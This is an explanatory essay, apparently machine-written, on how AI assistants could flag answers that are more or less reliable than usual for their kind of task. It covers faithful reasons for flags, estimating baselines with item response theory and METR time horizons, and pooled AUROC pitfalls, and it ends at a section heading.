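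Favourable flags also have no effect in a task class where the user already accepts ordinary answers. For example, someone who doesn't test formulas that are 99% reliable will use them untested with or without the flag. The absence of an unfavourable flag may also have much of the same effect as a favourable one. In the headline experiment, people were willing to share 46.0% of the true headlines stamped "TRUE". When only false headlines had stamps, they were willing to share 44.5% of the true ones. The increase over seeing no stamps did not differ significantly between the two designs.

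The case for flagging unusually reliable answers is stronger when the baseline is low. If a fifth of the tax answers are 95% likely to be right, flagging them lets users skip a fifth of their checks. The remaining tax answers are then only about 51% likely to be right, compared with 60% for all tax answers, so users would need to know that the absence of a flag is a mild warning.

A mistaken favourable flag is also harmful. If answers flagged as 95% reliable were right only 80% of the time, the average loss from accepting one would be 2, compared with 1 for checking it. I would therefore use favourable flags only in task classes that users normally have to check, and only for answers whose reliability is clearly above the checking line. The memorised MD5 hash of "hello" would qualify.

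## Does a stated reason make a flag more useful?

The flag on the migraine answer warns the user to check it. The reason given, that the drug is new and only one source covers it, also suggests where to start. But a reason helps only if the user can act on it and it correctly explains why the answer is less reliable. A language model can easily write a plausible reason that meets neither condition.

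### Why a comparison calls for a reason

An answer about drug interactions can be wrong because the assistant can't see the patient's records, its training data contained errors, or pharmacology is complicated. These problems affect its ordinary answers equally, so they can't explain why this one is less reliable.

Philosophers and psychologists call an account of such a difference a contrastive explanation. Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes research in which people explain an event by comparing it with something that didn't happen ("Why P rather than Q?") and ask mainly for explanations of things they find abnormal. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds the question "Why P but Q?", which compares two things that actually happened in different situations. A flag raises this second kind of question, since the user may wonder why this answer is unreliable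 when most of the assistant's answers about drug interactions are reliable. The paper builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which a good answer must name a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. The newness of the drug is such a cause, unlike the difficulty of pharmacology, which is common to both cases.

In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986), Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people pick out causes by looking for an abnormal condition. For example, a house fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but people blame the spark because oxygen is always present.

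People also use this habit in reverse, inferring what was abnormal from the reason they hear. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school but knows only one of them well. If she says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy", we infer that anatomy was her weak subject. In their experiments, people drew such inferences when they knew how the causes combined. A user who reads "because only one source covers this drug" will probably assume that the assistant usually has several. That reason is accurate but misleading if nearly all the assistant's answers rest on one source.

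A stated reason can also suggest a more normal cause, because people tend to name the more normal of two causes when either would have been enough alone. If a question is ambiguous and concerns a new drug, and either problem could spoil the answer, the assistant should probably mention both.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) draws on the idea that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The reason given with the migraine flag implies that the answer would have been more reliable with a second source. The user can therefore look for a second source, and the developer can test whether having one makes such answers more reliable.

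### Reasons that a user can check

Suppose an assistant flags the date of a treaty. If the reason is "the two sources disagree on the date", the user can open both sources and compare them. If the reason is "this topic is complex", the user has nothing to look up, and the same reason presumably applies just as much to the assistant's other answers about treaties.

A checkable reason can make more answers worth checking. The rule from the previous section is to check when *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*, so a quicker check raises the threshold. Suppose an error would waste 40 minutes and a full check takes 10. Checking is worthwhile only if the answer's chance of being right is below 75%. If the reason lets the user check the likeliest problem in 2 minutes, the threshold rises to 95%, or to 90% if this quicker check catches only half of the errors. An answer with an 85% chance of being right is therefore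 worth checking only if the user has the reason.

People seem to make a similar calculation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. The researchers suggested that earlier studies may have found explanations useless because the explanations didn't make checking easier.

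Even when the user can check a stated reason, they can't confirm that it made the answer less reliable. For example, two sources may give different dates, but the assistant might have recognised one as a typing error and ignored it.

### Explaining the uncertainty

People who see only a confidence score can still accept many wrong answers. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged an AI's classifications of blood cells while seeing its uncertainty scores. They agreed with the AI in 12 of the 30 cases where it was wrong. But some of those wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the experts weren't always ignoring a warning.

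Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether adding a reason to the score helps. They had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI got wrong. Everyone saw the verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which identified passages that agreed or conflicted. For each claim, participants chose to use the verdict or do more research.

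| Explanation shown | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People who read about the uncertainty used the fewest wrong verdicts, but the differences in reliance between groups were not significant (p = .164). The study was designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. It is much clearer that people opened less evidence when they were given an explanation, apparently because they treated it as a partial substitute for reading the documents.

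Similarly, in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the people who were given a score for each step of the reasoning checked less and reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. A stated reason may therefore lead a user to check only the problem it names. That saves time if the reason is right, but if it is wrong, the user may check the wrong thing and then stop.

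The quality of the reasons may also have limited their effect. For the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, the AI's verdict was "false" with 31% certainty. One of its three reasons was that the words "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim. A reader can check this match but would probably have little use for it. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory or confusing, while others used them to decide when to trust the system less.

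### Explaining the answer

In other experiments, participants saw an explanation of why the AI's answer was supposed to be right, so the results are weaker evidence about flags. But they suggest that an explanation works better when readers can compare it with something in front of them.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first asked 27 people to choose the missing panel in visual puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

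In a second experiment on such puzzles, 100 people worked in five groups of 20, and the AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. People who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of its errors (about 13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for those who saw the probability it gave each option. The differences in error correction across the four AI-assisted groups were not statistically significant (p = .055). These two groups also saw predictions from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the explanations and another model with the probabilities, so they were not necessarily correcting the same mistakes.

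The paper's account of these results has changed. According to SmarterArticles, the first version was titled "The Persuasion Paradox", and its abstract claimed that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". In August 2026 the researchers retitled the paper, removed the word "persuasion" and reported that the difference in error recovery was not significant. The later version is the better guide, particularly because the third experiment's results went in the opposite direction.

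That experiment gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The model's written explanations raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the answer alone and 47.0% for the answer with probabilities. People corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors with explanations and 35.0% with probabilities. An explanation of a logic question refers to statements that people can reread, whereas in a visual puzzle they have to translate words back into shapes. This could account for the contrast between the tasks, but the models and the quality of the probabilities also differed. On the LSAT questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

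In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Adding sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered it for wrong ones to 68.2%. Sources are therefore closer than explanations to what a flag should provide, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one.

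Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave the populations as around 430 million and 213 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers had not assigned the inconsistencies at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. But the difference in agreement suggests that some people will notice a problem if it is visible in the text.

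An assistant that noticed the contradiction about Brazil should correct its answer instead of flagging it. The same applies to any reason that it can resolve itself. A reason is worth showing when the assistant has tried to resolve it and couldn't, such as when two reputable sources disagree.

### A test for whether the reason is the real one

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable to people), utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals), and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its output). The participants in these experiments could judge plausibility, and their decisions measured utility, but neither their judgments nor their decisions could establish faithfulness.

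For a flag, the most important part of faithfulness is whether the named condition actually lowered the answer's reliability. Take the version of the pharmacy example in which the baseline is 90% and answers about new drugs are right 60% of the time. Suppose the flag gives the reason "only one source covers this drug". A developer could test it as follows:

1. Find questions for which only one source is available, whether or not the assistant flagged its answers, and compare the error rate with the baseline. If these answers are wrong no more often than usual, the reason is false.
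2. Give the assistant a second source for the same questions and ask again. If the reason is right, the departure should shrink.

The first step isn't enough alone. Drugs with only one source are nearly all new, so the assistant could be failing because it learned little about them in training, while the number of sources makes no difference. The second step can separate these explanations, provided that the developer also repeats the questions without the second source. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

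| What the assistant receives | One-source questions answered correctly | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 60% | 93% |
| The question and an irrelevant passage | 61% | 93% |
| The question and an additional source | 84% | 94% |

Adding a second source shrinks the departure from the original 90% baseline from −30 points to −6. Most of the problem was therefore the lack of a second source, though the last 6 points need another explanation. The extra source multiplies the odds of a right answer by 3.5 for the one-source questions but only by about 1.2 for the ordinary ones, so it doesn't improve all answers equally. Where a condition is hard to remove, the developer can add it to ordinary questions instead, for example by hiding all but one source on an older drug.

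A reason could pass this test even if something else triggered the flag. The assistant might have flagged the answer because of a low internal confidence score and generated a reason afterward. The developer can test for this by checking whether the flag disappears when the second source is added. What triggered the flag matters more to anyone auditing the flags than to the user, who mainly needs to know what would make the answer more reliable.

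### Do models know why they are uncertain?

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should explain why they are uncertain, but warns that this is even harder than explaining their answers. The evidence from 2025 supports the warning.

In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) built 650 cases in which a model's difficulty came from missing documents, an ambiguous question or its own limited ability. The best of six models identified the source of the difficulty in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 49%. Choosing "ambiguous question" every time would have been right in about 38%. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 20% of the cases where its own ability was the problem. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 97% and 2%.

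Such a mistake would lead the user to fix the wrong thing. In one of the researchers' examples, someone asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the model receives a document about classes in London. The model might ask whether the user means London, although the question was clear and the document was the problem. If the model then flagged the question as unclear, the user would waste time rewording it.

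Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested faithfulness more directly. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into claims and evidence, measured how much each word changed the model's uncertainty, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Faithful explanations should mention words with larger effects more often. When the researchers simply prompted three models to explain their uncertainty, the correlation between a word's effect and whether the explanation mentioned it was negative for every model on both datasets (−0.03 to −0.13), meaning that the models were slightly more likely to mention words that made little difference.

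The researchers' own method uses the model's internal attention weights to find passages that agree or conflict, then directs the model to write about them. This raised the correlation to at most 0.102. People rated these explanations as more helpful than the ordinary ones, but one version of the method produced more faithful explanations and the other more plausible ones. A developer who picked the explanations users liked best could therefore pick the less faithful ones. The test is rather crude, since a random adjective is seldom a real reason for doubt, and it measures effects on the model's uncertainty rather than its error rate.

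In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) came closest to removing the named condition. They collected ten answers to each question and had a second model work out why the answers differed. For example, answers to "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" were split between Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen because Meighen replaced Borden that July. A user could easily check that reason and ask about a particular month.

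The researchers then clarified the questions. For GPT-3.5 on a set of often ambiguous questions, uncertainty fell by 42% where the diagnosis was ambiguity and by 30% where it was missing knowledge. Clarification should help more with ambiguity, and it did, but the difference was small. The researchers had also selected questions on which the ten answers disagreed a lot. Some of that disagreement would have been chance, so asking the same questions again would probably have reduced it somewhat even without clarification.

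Supplying the missing knowledge had a larger effect. On physics questions where GPT-4o was very uncertain, a passage from the web about the concept it seemed to lack raised accuracy from 29.6% to 72.2%. For Llama3-8B, accuracy rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%. The reported results compare questions with and without the passage, so they don't show how much a passage on a different physics concept would have helped.

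These models mostly date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may explain their uncertainty better. A developer would need to test this before relying on it. A safer design would keep a list of conditions that have passed the removal test and let a flag name one only when the software can detect it, for instance by counting the sources. If none applies, the assistant should show the flag without a reason, because an invented reason could lead the user to check the wrong thing.

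## How can the typical reliability of a kind of task be estimated?

A flag compares an answer with the assistant's usual record on similar tasks, so the developer has to decide which tasks count as similar and measure the record on them. In the first pharmacy example, the baseline of 92% came from 1,000 graded answers, so its margin of error is about 2 percentage points. The migraine question also belongs to a group of 100 questions about new drugs, of which the assistant got 80% right, with a margin of about 8 points. Suppose five of those 100 concern new migraine drugs, and the assistant got four right. The true rate for questions about new migraine drugs could be from about 28% to more than 99%.

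The estimate depends on which class of tasks a request is assigned to, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. One request belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the closest matches usually have the least data. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the developer still has to decide how much of the estimate's precision to give up for a closer match.

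### How much the choice of class matters

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for the coding agents that the company's researchers use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

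If the two kinds of task were equally common, a single baseline for both would be 52%. With a flag threshold of 10 points, every ordinary monitoring task would get a favourable flag and every ordinary piece of serving code would get a warning. The flags would be accurate, but researchers would learn from them only which kind of work they had asked for.

The estimate also depends on what counts as success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the 25% as a 75% failure rate, though an agent that needed help hasn't necessarily failed. In an earlier OpenAI report, described by The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention, so counting those tasks as successes more than doubles the success rate for tasks of that length.

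Even a well-chosen class can mix very different tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A baseline of about 50% is a good forecast for someone who knows only how long a task takes, but the agent's real chance of success was close to 0% or 100% on about two thirds of the tasks.

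### Benchmark averages

The simplest way to get a baseline is to run the assistant on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and report the share it gets right. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 30 benchmarks covering 11,891 tasks and labels each task by occupation and industry. A developer could use such labels to calculate separate baselines for legal and clinical work, for example.

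The researchers found that progress differed a lot between kinds of work. The best agents had little room left to improve at function calling, which means choosing and using software tools, while office workflows remained the hardest group. But the researchers used the success rate of the best available agent on each task, so these results describe the whole field and can't serve as one assistant's baseline. Two agents that each solve a different half of a benchmark would together score 100% by this method, even though neither scores more than 50% alone.

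A benchmark's scoring rule may also be stricter or looser than the user's. One legal benchmark in the collection has 1,000 tasks with about 60 checks each, and it counts a task as a success only if every check passes. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 60 independent checks would pass all of them less than 5% of the time. That baseline would be far too pessimistic for a lawyer who wants a rough first draft, but perhaps not for one who plans to file the document unread.

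One model's baseline also can't be used for another model, even if their overall scores match. Yang and Wang, cited by Krsteski and colleagues, found that language models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of individual questions. Benchmark flaws such as inadequate tests can also misstate agents' performance by up to 100%, according to a finding cited in *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026).

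### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where some students answer different questions from others. It takes a table of which models solved which tasks and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The formula means that the natural log-odds of success are θ − β, so the chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

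Suppose a new model solves 73% of tasks of difficulty 1. The log-odds of 73% are about 1, so the model's ability is about 2. On tasks of difficulty 3, its log-odds should be −1, which means a 27% chance of success. The developer gets this estimate without running the model on those tasks.

To find the baseline for a class, the developer averages the predicted chances of success over its tasks. Averaging the difficulties first gives the wrong result. For example, half the tasks in a class might have a difficulty of −1 and half a difficulty of 3. The same model has a 95% chance on the easy half and 27% on the hard half, so the baseline is 61%. Averaging the difficulties first gives 1, and the model would have a 73% chance on a task of that difficulty.

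An agent's performance also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Ge and colleagues therefore split ability into two parts, so that the log-odds become θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − β. A developer can then estimate the success rate of a model and scaffold that have not been tested together, as long as there are earlier results for each.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to existing results covering 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The model fitted well, with an AUROC of 0.937 for telling successful attempts from failed ones. This was measured on the same results used to build the model, so it is likely to do worse on new ones.

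The Rasch model's main weakness is that it ranks tasks in the same order of difficulty for every AI. An assistant that is excellent at law and poor at chemistry gets a single ability score, which will be too low for law and too high for chemistry. The developer could estimate a separate ability for each subject, but each estimate would use less data. Krsteski and Meyer also point out that difficulty scores reflect other properties of a task, such as strict scoring or an environment that makes success impossible. If a broken test rejects every solution, the task will look very hard.

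### Success by task length

Difficulty scores have no natural unit, so METR uses the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula:

log-odds of success = α − *s* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time, α depends on the AI, and *s* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The AI's 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For an assistant with a 50% horizon of four hours and an invented *s* of 0.6, the formula gives these baselines:

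| Time a person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |

The data for such an estimate are expensive to collect, since METR runs each AI six times per task and hires professionals to do the same tasks under similar conditions. People typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR used the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of the task set that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, too few people succeeded or the times were missing or unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate.

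The time a task takes people doesn't always indicate how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, although it rose steadily outside that range. A developer could therefore put those tasks in one class and lose little. Nguyen and Fithian also cite attempts in other fields, where human time poorly predicted AI success on questions about videos and on a broad range of economically relevant work. A developer who wants baselines for medicine or law would need to test whether human time predicts AI success there.

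The typical reliability of long tasks is hard to estimate because there are few of them to test. METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured with version 1.1 of its task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that needs judgment than on coding. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A baseline from coding tasks of the same length would have been far too high for this task.

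The horizons also depend on how analysts process the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In the example above, a 20% reduction would lower the predicted success rate for a four-hour task from 50% to about 45%.

Errors in the human times could have a larger effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The predicted success rate for a four-hour task in the example could then be anywhere from 33% to 67%. This error would cancel out if the developer timed users' tasks with the same bias, but developers are more likely to guess those times. Accounting for people's failed attempts also raised the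 horizons by 28–47%.

### Graded samples of real use

A developer can avoid many of these problems by having people or software grade the answers to a random sample of real requests. This directly measures how the product performs on what its users ask. OpenAI's 79% and 25% are estimates of this general kind, since they concern work that its researchers gave to agents.

Random sampling will produce few examples of rare tasks. The developer can instead sample the same number of examples from each class of task, then weight the results by how common each class is to get an overall figure. Grading takes most of the effort. A programmer can often run a piece of code to see whether it works, but a pharmacist may need to search the literature to check one answer about a new drug.

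Some answers will remain hard to judge. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September success charts left out uncertain outcomes. Suppose graders find 70 answers right and 10 wrong but can't decide about 20. Excluding the 20 gives a success rate of 87.5%, but the true rate for the sample could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The true rate is probably below 87.5% if hard questions are also hard to grade.

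Software graders are cheaper but make their own mistakes. If one accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it will report a 65% success rate for a class where the true rate is 60%. A developer who has measured both acceptance rates against expert grades can correct the result:

(0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60

Users may also ask an AI harder questions after an upgrade, so the baseline could stay the same even though the new model is better. That baseline would still be right for flags, because it describes the assistant's current answers. It would mislead only people who used it to measure how much the model had improved.

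### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

A narrow class of tasks may have no graded answers, so researchers have tried to predict difficulty from a task's description and other features. These predictions could give a baseline for an unfamiliar kind of request, or show that one request is harder than others in its class. The model's own confidence might also show this, but measuring it usually requires the model to start answering.

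Ge and colleagues first used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of coding tasks that agents had already attempted. A language model then rated each task's properties, such as how much specialist knowledge it required, and another model converted the task's text into numbers representing its content. The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the ratings and these numbers, then combined a new task's predicted difficulty with an agent's known ability.

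On all four coding benchmarks, this method predicted success on new tasks significantly better than each agent's average success rate did. The improvement had to come from information about the tasks, because the averages already reflected which agents were better. The predictions also used the official solution and the tests. An assistant that receives a new request has neither, so it would have less information to base a prediction on.

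Krsteski and Meyer predicted the difficulty of a wider range of tasks from information available before an agent attempts them. They scored the predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of difficulty is perfect and about 0 when it is random. They adjusted the difficulty scores so that predictions had to rank tasks within each benchmark, which kept differences between easy and hard benchmarks from inflating the correlation.

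| Features used | Correlation on familiar benchmarks | Correlation on unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description and context | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| A small model's uncertainty about each next word in a written analysis of the task | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, predictions with a correlation of 0.399 put about 64% of pairs of tasks in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. On unseen benchmarks, the correlation of 0.225 corresponds to about 58%. Such predictions could help a developer choose which tasks to grade first, but they are too weak to set a baseline for a new kind of task.

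Knowing only which benchmark a task came from was quite informative. When Krsteski and Meyer gave every task its benchmark's average difficulty, these averages had a correlation of 0.519 with the original, unadjusted difficulty scores and predicted success with an AUROC of 0.806, although this method can't distinguish between two tasks in the same benchmark. Even treating every task as equally hard gave an AUROC of 0.715, because some agents are better than others. A developer should therefore measure the success rates of broad classes of tasks before trying to predict differences within them.

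Feature-based predictions can also help identify tasks that would distort a baseline. A task that turns out much harder than predicted may be impossible because of a fault in its setup. If a task is much easier than predicted, the model may have seen the answer in training. The developer should inspect both kinds of task before including them.

### How many graded tasks are enough?

For a random sample of *n* answers and a measured baseline *b*, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately:

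1.96 × √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*)

With 100 graded answers and a 90% success rate, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or about 6 points. Quadrupling the sample to 400 halves the margin to about 3 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,500 answers.

A 6-point margin is large compared with a 10-point flag threshold. If the assistant estimates that an answer is 8 points less reliable than usual, the true gap could be from 2 to 14 points, even if its estimate of that answer's reliability is exactly right. The developer could avoid flagging such borderline cases or collect more grades before turning flags on.

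Estimating reliability takes especially large samples when an AI rarely fails at a kind of task. An assistant that gets 100 out of 100 unit conversions right could still have an error rate of up to about 3%, so that result isn't enough for a user who needs 99% accuracy. Similarly, METR says it doesn't report the task length at which an AI succeeds 99% of the time because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

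Running the same tasks repeatedly helps less than adding new ones. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the attempts had been independent and success had depended only on the AI and the task's length.

The mixed results for GPT-5 show how much this can matter. If an AI attempts 100 tasks of the same kind six times each, and always succeeds at a third of them, always fails at a third and succeeds half the time at the rest, the 600 attempts give about as much information about that kind of task as 138 attempts at different tasks. The correct margin of error is about 8 percentage points, but a developer who treated the attempts as independent would calculate 4.

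### Pooling small classes

Suppose an assistant gets 6 out of 12 answers right in a narrow class, while similar classes average 80%. The 12 answers alone suggest a baseline of 50%, with a margin of about 28 points. Using 80% instead would ignore them. Pooling combines the two by treating the average for similar classes as if it were a number of extra graded answers. If *k* of *n* answers are right, and the average *b*₀ counts as *m* extra answers, the estimate is:

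(*k* + *m* *b*₀) / (*n* + *m*)

With *m* at 20, the average contributes 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The estimate is (6 + 16)/(12 + 20) = 22/32, or about 69%. Its margin is roughly 16 points, well below 28 but still large. As the class gets more graded answers, the borrowed average matters less. With 60 out of 120 right, the estimate would be 54%.

The right value of *m* depends on how much the true success rates of similar classes vary. If they are all close to 80%, a result of 6 out of 12 is probably bad luck. The same result is better evidence that this class is harder if the rates vary widely. If the true rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for success rates, then *m* = *b*₀(1 − *b*₀)/*v* − 1, where *v* is their variance.

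| Standard deviation of the true rates | *m* | Estimate for 6 out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 99 | 77% |
| 9 points | about 20 | 69% |
| 20 points | 3 | 56% |

The developer can estimate this variance from classes that have plenty of data, after subtracting the variation expected from chance alone. A handful of classes won't give a precise estimate, so it helps to check whether the flags change with several values of *m*.

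Pooling can give a badly wrong estimate if the classes seem similar but have different success rates. Suppose a developer knows that agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and uses this rate as a prior worth 20 answers for serving code. If the agents then succeed at 3 out of 12 serving tasks, pooling gives 59%, although the 12 results alone give 25%, which matches OpenAI's estimate. A developer could easily group the two kinds of task together because both are technical work on AI models. The prior should come from classes with similar success rates, whatever their subject.

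### Mismatched and outdated baselines

A precise benchmark result can still misestimate an AI's reliability on real requests. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most valuable work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole than under automatic scoring.

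Part of the mismatch may come from the mix of tasks. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. A benchmark with 80% easy questions would give a baseline of 86%, but if only 40% of users' questions are easy, their baseline is 68%. The developer can correct this by weighting the two success rates by how often each kind of question occurs in real use. This weighting won't help if the users' hard questions are harder than the benchmark's, so the developer still needs to grade some answers from real use.

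A baseline can also become outdated within months. Among OpenAI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the increases don't measure improvement in the agents alone. The baseline would need updating whatever caused the increases.

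An assistant still using the March figure in October would treat an ordinary two-to-four-hour task as 23 points more reliable than usual. With a 10-point threshold, it would flag typical work as unusually reliable. If the baseline rose steadily, by about 3.3 points a month, the March figure would have been wrong by more than the threshold after roughly three months.

When a new model replaces an old one, the developer can use the old baseline as a prior with a low weight. If the old model was right 80% of the time and the new one gets 45 out of 50 answers right, counting the old baseline as 20 answers gives an estimate of 87%. The weight should be lower after a major upgrade than after a small one.

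A developer can update the estimates faster with item response theory. The developer runs the new model on a fixed set of tasks with known difficulties, estimates its ability and recalculates the chance of success for every class of task. If ability rises by 0.5, an 80% chance of success becomes about 87%, and a 25% chance becomes about 35%. But this assumes that the new model improved equally at everything, and Krsteski and colleagues found that programming was improving fastest while function calling had little room left to improve. The developer should therefore replace these estimates with results from the new model's graded answers as soon as possible, starting with the classes where mistakes do the most harm.

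## Can a model tell when an answer is less reliable than usual for its kind?

To flag answers that are less reliable than usual, a developer needs a baseline and a signal that varies within the task class and tends to indicate lower reliability when the answer is wrong. Many tests of AI confidence can't show whether a model has such a signal, because they score different kinds of question together.

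### Why pooled scores mislead

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about capital cities and 100 chess puzzles. It gets 95 capitals and 50 puzzles right, and it states 95% confidence for every capital and 50% for every puzzle. Its AUROC is the average score over all 7,975 pairings of one of its 145 right answers with one of its 55 wrong ones.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Score per pair |
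|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Puzzle | 95 × 50 = 4,750 | 1 |
| Puzzle | Capital | 50 × 5 = 250 | 0 |
| Capital | Capital | 95 × 5 = 475 | ½ |
| Puzzle | Puzzle | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | ½ |

The pooled AUROC is (4,750 + 237.5 + 1,250)/7,975, or about 0.78, but within each class it is only 0.5. This assistant could report its baseline for each class accurately, but it could never flag an answer that was more or less reliable than usual for its class.

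Pooling can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model has an AUROC of 0.7 within each class, and its confidence in right answers has the same distribution for capitals as for puzzles, as does its confidence in wrong answers. Its pooled AUROC is also 0.7, which looks worse than the first model's 0.78, although only the second model could support flags. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns about such reversals and relates them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reports some reversals in real results from language models, though they were sensitive to how answers were labelled and confidence scores were calibrated.

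A similar problem arises when a model answers the same question many times. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how certain five models were of each next word or word fragment in their answers to maths and science questions. For every model and every measure of certainty, the scores were better at identifying questions the model usually got right than at identifying the right answers to a single question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were little better than chance at identifying those right answers.

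That is a problem for an assistant that generates several answers and shows the one it is most certain of. It is less of a problem for flags, which compare answers to different questions. When a question is harder than most in its class, there is already reason to expect a less reliable answer.

### How well confidence works within a class

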